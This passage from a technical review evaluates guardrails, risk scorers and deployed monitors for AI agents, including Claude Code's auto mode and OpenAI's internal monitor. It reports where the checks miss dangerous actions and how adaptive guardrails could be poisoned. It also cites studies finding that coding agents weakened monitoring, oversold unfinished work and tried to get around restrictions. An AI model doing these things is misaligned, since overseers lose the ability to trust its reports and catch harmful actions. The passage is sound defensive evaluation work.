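The researchers took 40 desktop tasks that an agent could already complete and altered the computer to create 45 versions with a hidden hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to save some slides under a name that another file on the desktop already has. In another, the user asks it to clear the YouTube browsing history, and the history includes two pages from other sites with "youtube" in their addresses. The user's instruction never changes, and each task still has a safe solution. A script checks whether the agent finished the task and whether it preserved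 what it should have left alone.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the guardrail was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had scored best on a separate test of single actions. Before each action, the guardrail received the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action. If it blocked the action, it gave a reason, and the agent could revise its proposal twice before the run ended.

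| Outcome of 45 tasks | Agent alone | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed unsafely | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Ended after repeated blocks | 0 | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted another unsafe run. It also halted a run that had been safe without it. Three changes in 45 tasks are so few that rerunning the unguarded agent might produce as many.

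The same guardrail had looked much better when tested on single actions. Human annotators labeled 324 proposed actions as appropriate, unrelated to the task or unsafe, and Gemini chose the same label as they did for 79.9%. If both unrelated and unsafe actions should be blocked, its published scores imply that it wrongly blocked two or three of the 80 appropriate actions and let through about 10% of the other 244.

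But most of those 244 actions were easy to reject. For 217 of them, the researchers had asked Gemini to look at the screen and invent a new task, so the action had nothing to do with what the user wanted. Gemini seems to have blocked all 217, and having invented them may have helped. The other 27 came from runs of the hazardous tasks, and the scores imply that Gemini let through at least 24 of these. Its false-negative rate was therefore about 10% overall but about 90% on the kind of action that decides whether these tasks end safely.

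Those actions are difficult to judge because they look like progress. Clicking "Save" is a sensible way to save slides, but the screen may not show that the file name is already in use. A guardrail can approve dozens of harmless clicks, but if it also approves the one that overwrites the file, the run is unsafe. Even if it blocks that click, the agent still has to choose another file name.

A guardrail that had learned to check the destination folder, as AGrail can, might do better on the file-saving tasks. Running AGrail with and without its memory on OSGuard's tasks, with the same file-inspection tool in both cases, would test this and separate the effect of learning from that of access to the tool.

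### When the guardrail changes after the test

Suppose a company tests its email guardrail on 300 dangerous emails and the guardrail catches them all. The company can be 95% confident that the guardrail misses fewer than about 1% of such emails. If the guardrail learns a new exception the next day, that figure applies to the previous version.

AGrail's accuracy depended on the guardrail's history. When Luo and colleagues ran the same examples in different orders, accuracy with GPT-4o mini averaged 72.8% and varied by about 8 points. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it varied by only about 1 point, so a stronger model may reduce this effect.

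Test results can also become outdated when a guardrail is used on different tasks, even if the guardrail itself doesn't change. DeAction, an earlier guardrail for computer-use agents, reportedly scored 84% on the benchmark its developers published with it. With the same underlying model, it scored 58% on OSGuard's single actions.

The most practical response is to number each version of a guardrail and retest it before release. Sangfor's system comes closest to testing this approach. It retrains its classifier in separate rounds, gives a model more training if it falls short, and produced six successive updates. Ming and colleagues report that the classifier learned to handle new threats while keeping its general screening ability. Retesting is much harder for a guardrail like AGrail, which can change after every action, and freezing it between tests would lose much of the benefit of letting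 it adapt.

A company may not have to repeat every test after updating a guardrail. If an update only adds blocks, the guardrail will still stop every action it stopped before, so the old false-negative rate remains an upper limit for the same actions and only the false-positive rate needs retesting. An update that only adds exceptions can't create new false positives on those actions, so the company only needs to retest the false-negative rate. It could therefore release new blocks quickly and hold back new exceptions until it has tested them thoroughly. AutoSpec makes both kinds of edit and sometimes combines them, so its updates would need both tests.

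Adaptive guardrails also depend on the quality of the experience they learn from. Ma and colleagues suggest that AutoSpec could learn from users' decisions to approve or reject an agent's actions. Their experiment used careful manual labels, but in ordinary use people may approve many actions reflexively, as Anthropic suspects they do in Claude Code. If AutoSpec treated each approval as proof that an action was safe, it could learn exceptions for actions that nobody had properly examined. An attacker might also try to supply misleading experience.

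*SafeCoEvo* (2026) addresses this by instructing its model to store a lesson only after official feedback confirms a failure. The lesson must apply to future tasks and must not contain private data or the text of an attack. This filter is sensible, but in a company somebody would have to provide the official feedback. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent audit of each protective tool that its system creates.

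The AGrail paper tested whether the system could recover from bad checks in its memory. When the memory was filled with irrelevant and redundant checks, it settled close to the correct ones within about four rounds. But the test covered only one action at a time, and the bad checks weren't designed to make a dangerous action look safe, so it provides little evidence about how AGrail would cope with an attacker.

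Some kinds of changes to a guardrail are harder to audit than others. An auditor can read AutoSpec's exception for temporary files and ask whether the company ever keeps anything important in such files. AGrail's checks are also in plain language, but a model decides each time which of them to keep and how to apply them. A retrained classifier has no such rules or checks to read, so the auditor has to rely on tests and records of the training data.

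The strongest protection would be a fixed core of rules that learning cannot relax. The company would run the core beside the adaptive guardrail and let an action through only if both allowed it. Schneider's proof that monitors running side by side enforce all their rules supports this design, provided a monitor can enforce each rule. None of these experiments tested this design. AutoSpec does the opposite and edits the expert rules. *LiSA* (2026) keeps its base guardrail fixed and adapts through lessons from occasional user reports, but the fixed base gives no protection if a later lesson can overrule it. Hu and colleagues propose, but did not test, a "zero-trust zone" for the most dangerous topics, where even a highly trusted user would need a human expert's approval.

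Learning also cannot correct mistakes in a fixed core. The expert rules in AutoSpec's code test raised 31 false alarms, and learning removed nearly all of them. If those rules had been in the core, all 31 would have remained. The core should therefore be small and contain only rules with very few legitimate exceptions, such as a ban on card numbers in outgoing mail.

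## Risk assessors: how a running estimate is made and tested

A risk assessor gives a number rather than the yes or no that a rule gives. A company can use this number to let an agent's low-scoring emails go out, send middling ones to a person and block the rest. This only works if the number predicts well what the agent will do, which is harder to test than whether a rule fired.

### Scoring one action, or keeping a belief about the run

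The simplest design scores each action alone. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines risk as expected harm, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. If an email containing payment details has a 2% chance of reaching the wrong person and the company puts the harm at $5,000, the risk is $100. An email with only a delivery date might have the same 2% chance but a harm of $10, for a risk of 20 cents. Other assessors leave out severity and use a classifier's probability that the action is bad. If the classifier predicts whether an email will be misdirected, both emails get the same score.

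Scoring actions one at a time can miss a danger that builds up over several actions. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, at a company where transfers of $5,000 need a second approval. Each transfer looks ordinary, but together they get around the approval rule.

The alternative is to keep a running belief about a hidden state, such as whether the agent is "on task" or "off course", and update it after each observation. Suppose the assessor for the email agent starts with a 5% belief that the agent is off course. It assumes that at each step an agent that is on task has a 2% chance of going off course, and one that is off course has a 90% chance of staying there. Before looking at the next step, the belief is therefore

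0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 6.4%.

The agent then opens the record of a customer who has nothing to do with the order. Suppose agents do this in 40% of steps when they are off course and 5% when they are on task. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it predicted the observation:

(0.40 × 0.064) / (0.40 × 0.064 + 0.05 × 0.936) = 35%.

If the agent opens another unrelated record at the next step, the same calculation gives 80%.

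The difficulty is finding the 40% and the 5%. An agent's observations include emails, documents and tool results, and nobody has a table of how likely each one is in each state. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, has a language model read the evidence and assign a probability *q* to each state. The new belief in a state is then proportional to

*q*^*η* × (belief before the observation),

where *η* lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much the model's opinion counts.

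This substitution can go wrong because Bayes' rule needs the probability of the evidence given the state, while the model supplies the probability of the state given the evidence. Suppose the model reads the first unrelated look-up and reports a 30% chance that the agent is off course. Although 30% is well above the earlier 6.4%, the formula compares it with the 70% for "on task", so with *η* at 1 the belief falls to 2.8%. The method works as intended only if the model judges the evidence as though both states had been equally likely beforehand. A companion paper, *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), calls the gap between the inferred belief and the ideal one "filtering risk" and warns that an agent with excellent forecasts and policy can still perform poorly if its beliefs are inaccurate.

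### Calibration, and why it is hard to check

A score is calibrated if it matches how often things go wrong, so about a fifth of the actions scored 0.2 should turn out bad. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 if the action was bad, 0 if not).

Calibration is different from the ability to tell good from bad. An assessor that gave every email the company's average rate of bad emails would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell which emails were bad. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) measured both qualities in verifiers that estimate how likely an agent is to reach the right answer. One verifier's probabilities were off by about 2 percentage points on average on a set of medical questions, and another's were off by 18 points on a set of mathematics problems. Yet the two were almost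 equally good at ranking successful runs above failing ones (0.70 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A company can check a score of 0.2 with a few hundred labeled actions, but a score of 0.001 is much harder to check. If 1,000 actions with that score produce no bad outcomes, the true rate could still be 0.003, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Blocking actions also makes scores harder to check, because if the software stops every email that scores above 0.5, the company never learns how many of them would have done harm.

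A company could have another model label the outcomes, but when bad actions are rare, the model's false alarms may outnumber them. For example, if the model recognizes 90% of bad actions and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones as bad, it will mark almost 6% of actions as bad in a group where only 1% are. An assessor that correctly gave those actions a score of 0.01 would seem to underestimate the risk nearly sixfold, and adjusting it to match the labels would make it less accurate.

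Even a perfectly calibrated score doesn't limit false alarms. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance, and both figures are accurate. An operator who stops every run with a chance of success below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the low-scoring group is so large.

### E-valuator: a limit on false alarms over a whole run

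E-valuator takes the scores that any verifier produces, step by step, and decides when to raise an alarm. Its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. After each step *t* it calculates

*M*ₜ = *p*(scores so far, if the run will fail) / *p*(scores so far, if it will succeed).

A ratio of 20 means that the scores so far are 20 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The ratio starts at 1. In a successful run, its expected value at the next step always equals its current value, so it doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality is a theorem that limits the chance of such a ratio *ever* reaching 1/α to at most α. An alarm at 20 would therefore go off in at most 5% of successful runs, however long they last and however often the software checks. By contrast, repeating an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every step would flag more and more successful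 runs as they went on.

Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so E-valuator estimates their ratio from past runs labeled as successes or failures. It uses half of these runs to train a simple classifier for each step, which predicts success from the scores so far, and converts the prediction into an estimate of *M*ₜ. Because this estimate may be wrong, Ville's threshold is no longer safe, so E-valuator uses the other half of the runs to set a new one. It takes the highest value that *M*ₜ reached in each successful run and sets the threshold so that few of these peaks exceed it, with a margin for sampling error.

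The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration runs produce a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. For an overall limit of 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues would set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which requires at least 116 successful calibration runs. A limit of 1% requires at least 765. With fewer runs than required, E-valuator never raises an alarm.

The labels must be right, and the successful runs used for calibration must be independent samples from the same distribution as later successful runs. The verifier doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good, and the scores within a run can depend on one another in any way.

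The researchers tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering sets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). On three of the six sets, an agent used tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated the agent's chance of success after each tool call. On the other three, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step without tools, and a specialized model scored each step. The researchers calibrated the method on 20% of the runs, tested it on the rest and repeated this with 50 random splits.

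E-valuator kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six datasets. The table compares it with other ways of using the same verifier on HotpotQA, with the limit set at 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score with a threshold set from past runs | 12% | 36% |
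| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Of the two methods that stayed within the limit, E-valuator caught more failing runs. But 40% is a lenient limit, and few companies would accept an alarm that stopped 31% of good runs. Under a stricter limit, E-valuator would catch fewer failures.

Stopping bad runs early also saved some computation. On MATH, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. This is a small gain, since skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84%. The best result on any dataset was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

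The most important limit for a company using such a test on a working agent is that the guarantee applies only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. If the company switches the email agent to another model, gives it a new tool or starts using it for refunds, successful runs may get different scores. For instance, if the new model takes more steps, a verifier that gives long runs lower scores could start flagging far more than 5% of good runs. E-valuator doesn't detect such a change, so the company would have to collect new labeled runs and set the threshold again.

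The limit is also an average over all successful runs. A 5% rate could mean 2% on the 90% of requests that are routine and 32% on the 10% that are unusual.

The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the two hypotheses and limit misses instead. But the user would then have to set the threshold from failing runs, and a 5% limit would require at least 116 of them. A company may never have recorded that many runs that did serious harm. New kinds of attack would also break the assumption that future runs resemble past ones.

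Finally, "failure" in these experiments meant a wrong answer, so an agent that leaked a customer's address but reported the right delivery date would have counted as a success. The researchers suggest using E-valuator to detect harmful runs early, but they have not tested this.

### How researchers tested the hidden-state models

Researchers have tested hidden-state models much less thoroughly. Of three recent proposals, only Dixon's paper uses real data, and its hidden state describes the stock market, not an agent. It uses daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large American companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A language model estimated the probability that the market was in each of four regimes, from "risk-on" to "crisis", and the filter smoothed these estimates over time. A simple formula then turned the smoothed estimates into a position in the fund.

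Dixon's risk measure, Belief-at-Risk, is the product of three quantities: how uncertain the belief is, one plus the size of its latest change, and the average loss on the worst 5% of recent days. It peaked between March and June 2025, during upheaval over tariffs and then fighting between Israel and Iran. Dixon takes this as support for the measure, but the support is weak because a measure that includes recent losses would be expected to rise in a turbulent market. A stronger test would have checked whether the beliefs were right. Dixon defines a Brier score for this but reports no value.

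The formula also has a serious gap. When the agent is almost certain of its belief, the first quantity is close to zero, and so is the product. Belief-at-Risk would therefore give a confident agent with a wrong model a score near zero, even though Dixon warns that such an agent can be very risky.

Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate, allows an action only if the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds an estimate of unobserved risk by a safety margin. The risk estimate combines changes in the agent's behavior, unequal treatment of different groups, and sequences of actions that are harmful only in combination. Marín and Chaudhary wrote the software but did not measure its detection rate or false alarms. They applied the equations to two invented scenarios, using numbers they had chosen.

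In the first scenario, the agent attempts the five $4,800 transfers. RiskGate's overall index, which runs from −1 to 1, starts at 0.913, hardly moves and stays in the safe region. A separate fixed rule blocks the fifth transfer. The rule covers three or more payments to one account that are each below the approval limit but together exceed it. The third transfer already met those conditions, but in the scenario the first four, totalling $19,200, go through before the rule acts. An automaton with a counter, of the kind Schneider described, could have enforced this rule without any estimate of risk.

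In the second scenario, a loan agent gradually starts to block more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications, the index is still 0.76, and its trend predicts trouble at about application 1,519, but the agent would break the fairness limit at about application 481. The index is a weighted average, so two good measurements offset the one that is getting worse. RiskGate intervenes at application 300 only because the researchers gave it a separate target for the gap between groups.

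The component that adjusts RiskGate's thresholds may also move them in the wrong direction. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed dangers, but the component loses two points for a false positive and one for a false negative. If those terms have their usual meanings, this would train the component to let more through.

CENTRY, the most ambitious of the three, monitors only an AI system's inputs and outputs, and infers separate risk ratings for its data, hardware and model. It predicts the next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one was, and updates its estimate of which component is responsible. It can then restrict that component, for example by cutting off a source of documents.

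The paper contains 28 theorems but no experiment. Its one example is an invented assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer, but the assistant gives a confident answer with no source. The example attributes this surprise mainly to the data. Banerjee and Raju supplied the numbers behind that inference instead of deriving them from observations, so the example explains the steps clearly but can't show that CENTRY would find the right cause. They acknowledge that problems with data, hardware and models can look the same from outside.

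Banerjee and Raju propose a good test. Researchers would damage one component at a time, for instance by degrading the data or using a less robust model, and check that the matching rating rises while the others stay roughly the same. In an equivalent test for an email agent, researchers would deliberately send some runs off course and count how many steps the assessor took to detect the problem.

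### What a falling score shows

One of CENTRY's simpler theorems explains why a low score may not mean a low risk. Let α be the probability that the rating exceeds its limit, and η the probability that the true risk is over budget while the rating looks acceptable. The probability that the true risk is over budget is then at most

η + α.

A company that adjusts its agent until the rating never exceeds the limit has reduced α to zero. But η depends on what the scorer misses, and if η is 10%, the theorem still allows a 10% chance that the true risk is too high. Tuning the agent to the score could even increase η if the agent changes in ways the scorer doesn't detect.

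A score can also move when the agent has not changed. RiskGate's index measures how far behavior is from a threshold, as a fraction of that threshold. If RiskGate tightens the threshold, the index falls. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their forecast can't distinguish this drop from one caused by a real change in the agent.

The risk scores in Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, are a useful test case because the researchers held many more conditions constant. The team, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, attacked an NVIDIA research assistant that searches documents and the web and then writes a report. They ran 21 attacks in each of 22 scenarios and repeated every attack five times, for 2,310 runs in total. At three stages of each run, a scorer rated the attack's success from 0 to 1. In most scenarios the scorer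 was GPT-4.1, which could assign 0, 0.5 or 1, and in the rest it was a program that looked for particular text.

These scores measure how well the chosen attacks worked. They don't account for how often anyone would attempt such an attack or how much harm it would do, so they don't measure risk in Banerjee and Raju's sense. An average of 0.5 could mean that half of the attacks worked completely or that all of them worked partly.

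The researchers then took a few scenarios in which the assistant had consistently put unrelated links or phrases into its reports. When they added an instruction against this to the assistant's final step, the average score fell by about half, but in every scenario at least one attack still scored the maximum of 1.

The fall shows that the assistant followed these attacks less often. The tasks were the same, and in two of the scenarios a program checked for an exact piece of text, so a lenient judge can't explain the improvement there. But the new instruction described the behavior that the scorer was looking for, so the result is weak evidence about the other scenarios. The best attack still worked, and an attacker who can keep trying cares more about the best attack than the average one. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't measure whether the reports became less useful. A prompt that made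 the assistant leave out every link, including proper references, might have scored even better.

Where GPT-4.1 did the scoring, its errors matter too. On 99 final reports that people also labeled, it gave the same score as they did 76.8% of the time, and its average score was 0.27 compared with their 0.30. That is close enough to detect a fall by half, provided GPT-4.1 makes the same kinds of mistakes before and after the change. A fall of a few hundredths could be due to its errors alone.

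In a second experiment, the team sent the assistant 2,200 harmful requests. Safety instructions and a small guard model together reduced the share that succeeded from 24% to 3.7%. The researchers used a different model as the judge so that it would not automatically miss the same things as the guard. But three candidate judges agreed with one another only 66% of the time, so the exact percentages depend on the choice of judge.

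If an email agent's risk score falls, the company using it can rerun the assessor on an old set of labeled runs. If those scores have fallen too, the assessor has changed. If they haven't, people should still read a random sample of the agent's recent low-scoring emails, because any bad emails the assessor has started to miss would be among them. Suppose the assessor used to flag 80 of 100 bad emails a month and now flags 40. The agent may be sending only 50 bad emails, with the assessor still catching 80% of them, or it may still be sending 100, with the assessor catching only 40%. The low-scoring emails would include 10 bad ones in the first case and 60 in the second.

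## Measurements from deployed monitors

A company that deploys an agent collects far more data about its checks than an experiment could, and the data come from real tasks. But most of the data concern actions that a check flagged, so the company has to estimate what the checks missed some other way. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example, because Anthropic has published its design, error rates from March 2026 and a larger set of tests from August.

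### Which calls auto mode checks

Anthropic sorts tool calls in auto mode into three tiers. Calls in the first two go ahead unchecked, and those in the third go to the classifier. The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and any calls the user has chosen to always allow. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review later through version control. The third covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

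To avoid interruptions, many users had set Claude Code to allow every shell command or every Python script. If those rules had stayed in force, the classifier would never have received the calls that could do the most damage. Auto mode therefore suspends broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will inevitably be incomplete.

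The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags a call, the second stage reads the same input and reasons before deciding. Auto mode blocks the call only if both stages flag it. The second stage therefore removes false alarms but adds misses, whereas requiring two checkers to approve an action would do the opposite. The March figures imply that the second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless calls that the first had flagged, and about 11% of the dangerous ones.

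Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's reasoning or what its tools returned. Anthropic removes the agent's own text so that claims in it, for instance that the user had already approved something, can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It removes tool results because hostile instructions usually enter through web pages and files. As a result, the classifier can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" that the user never mentioned, the agent may have found the name in a query result or made it up.

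Anthropic also varied how much information the classifier received. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging dangerous actions, possibly because a longer record gives the agent's framing more influence. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. PolicyGuard had a similar problem when Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from its input.

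Much of the classifier's work is deciding what the user authorized. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, disabling logs or skipping a code review. Under these instructions, anything the agent chose on its own also counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit a mass deletion. In one case that Anthropic describes from its own offices, auto mode caught the mismatch when an agent that had to set up read-only billing access chose a role with full administrative control.

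Authorization is harder to judge when one agent delegates part of a job to another, because the second agent's classifier would treat the instruction as a user's request. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handoff and can refuse it. It checks again when the second agent returns its results, but can then only add a warning.

### The March 2026 error rates

The error rates that Anthropic published in March differ greatly in precision. The 0.4% false-positive rate was measured on 10,000 real tool calls by employees (95% confidence interval about 0.3% to 0.5%), and the 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 artificial leaks (about 4.4% to 7.3%). Both samples are large enough to make these intervals fairly narrow.

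The 17% miss rate on real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user had authorized, is much less certain. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52, and the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is 9/52, *n* is 52 and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result runs from about 9% to 30%. If a company's agents attempted 100 such actions a year, the classifier might let through 9 of them or 30. Even the count of nine is an inference. The 6.6% miss rate for the first stage does not match any whole number out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

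The sample also excludes dangerous actions that everybody overlooked, because all 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterward. If the classifier misses overlooked actions more often than the ones people caught, its true miss rate is above 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't help with these cases, since the classifier already identified the commands as dangerous.

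### Approval fatigue

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how the actions would otherwise be checked. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission prompts, but arguably a step backward for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

Few users seem to read permission prompts carefully. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March and 97% in August, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, but the contrast fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after dozens of harmless ones.

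Anthropic's August study tested this directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

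| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also shows how far two checks overlap, which the experiments on verifier agents did not measure. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that put reviewers like these behind the classifier might feel much safer while gaining almost no protection.

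Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same.

The artificial setting probably made the testers careless, because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by clicking "approve". An engineer with access to a live customer database might look harder. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether people become more alert after catching one.

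The 89% figure has weaknesses too. The vendor inserted each command in place of an ordinary prompt, so many of the commands may have had little to do with the task. Such commands can be much easier to reject than a harmful step that looks like progress. In the OSGuard experiment, the guardrail seems to have blocked every unrelated action but missed about nine in ten of those that looked like progress. Anthropic also does not report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the 1,053 sessions tested many people but tested the classifier on only a few dozen different commands.

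Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these problems to explain all of it. The result is good evidence that the classifier does better than inattentive approval, but it doesn't estimate what a careful reviewer would catch.

### Evidence from ordinary use

Real sessions avoid the artificial setting but introduce other problems. Anthropic analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared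 in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer interviews that Anthropic published, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. If many people do the same, the manual sessions had more opportunities for production-level harm and would look worse even if both kinds of check were equally good.

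The percentages also depend on what the pipeline flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 sessions in each contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged or what share of all sessions that was.

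The model's grading could favor auto mode as well. Auto mode's classifier mostly fails by inferring consent that the user didn't give, and the grader had to answer nearly the same question. If the grader made the same mistake, it would mark harmful actions that auto mode let through as requested by the user, and the 2.4% would not include them. People could test this by grading a sample of the sessions.

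Customers' figures are even harder to interpret. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. Gusto would need to examine the blocked calls to find out how many were dangerous.

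Some customers have also narrowed what auto mode may approve. At Garner Health, a health technology company, a manager configured it not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. Under that rule, a person would have to review every message the email agent in the earlier examples tried to send.

Outsiders have begun to measure how often coding agents misbehave in real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) used a language model to grade about 8,600 sessions for two behaviors. The first was weakening monitoring or review without permission, and the second was overselling success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences.

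| Severe cases | Public SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened monitoring or review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Oversold success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Zhang designed the grading to avoid false positives among severe cases, so it may have missed some real ones. Even so, the difference between the two groups is large enough to matter to anyone buying a monitor. A much larger share of the same monitor's alarms would be false at an organization like Transluce, because there would be few real cases to find.

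### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also hired outside companies to attack auto mode. Trajectory Labs tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This result is good for the product but provides very little evidence about the classifier. Without auto mode, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was already 0.09%, which is what two successes in 2,160 attempts (720 on each of three models) would give. If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, another 2,160 attempts would still have about a 14% chance of producing no successes.

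The ten attempts at each scenario were also likely to succeed or fail together, so the test may be closer to 72 independent trials than to 720. Zero successes in 72 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4%.

The same evaluation produced better evidence about Auto-review, a mode that serves a similar purpose in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review. Codex did worse than Claude Code overall, but the model failed often enough without Auto-review for a difference to show. Anthropic notes that the test left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

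Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never received. Of these unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks matters more because it suggests that the improvement wasn't confined to the examples Anthropic had studied.

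Auto mode therefore has several miss rates, each for a different set of dangerous actions:

| Test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions, March | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial leaks, March | 5.7% |
| 1,053 sessions with a planted command, August | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, before strengthening | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, after strengthening | 7% |

Only the first row comes from actions that agents attempted in real work. It has the smallest sample and covers an older version of the classifier. Anthropic's August article gives no new figure for those actions, so the public cannot tell whether the changes reduced the mistakes about consent.

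### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI also monitored the coding agents that its employees use but, unlike auto mode, its monitor reviewed actions after they had taken place. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had read and done, including its reasoning, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the monitor had found agents trying to get around restrictions but no real examples of sabotage or scheming.

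The two companies made opposite choices about whether the monitor should read the agent's reasoning. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. A classifier that never reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose reasoning hides a bad intention, as long as the action itself breaks a rule. A monitor that reads the reasoning may catch an agent whose reasoning reveals a bad intention even though its actions look harmless.

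The second approach works only while the reasoning remains informative, and monitoring seems to be getting harder. Pre-release tests by Britain's AI Security Institute indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the system card for its Astra model, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI calls the model's underlying alignment, rather than monitoring, the main way to avoid harm in large-scale external use. It describes the main value of monitoring as greater visibility into misbehavior.

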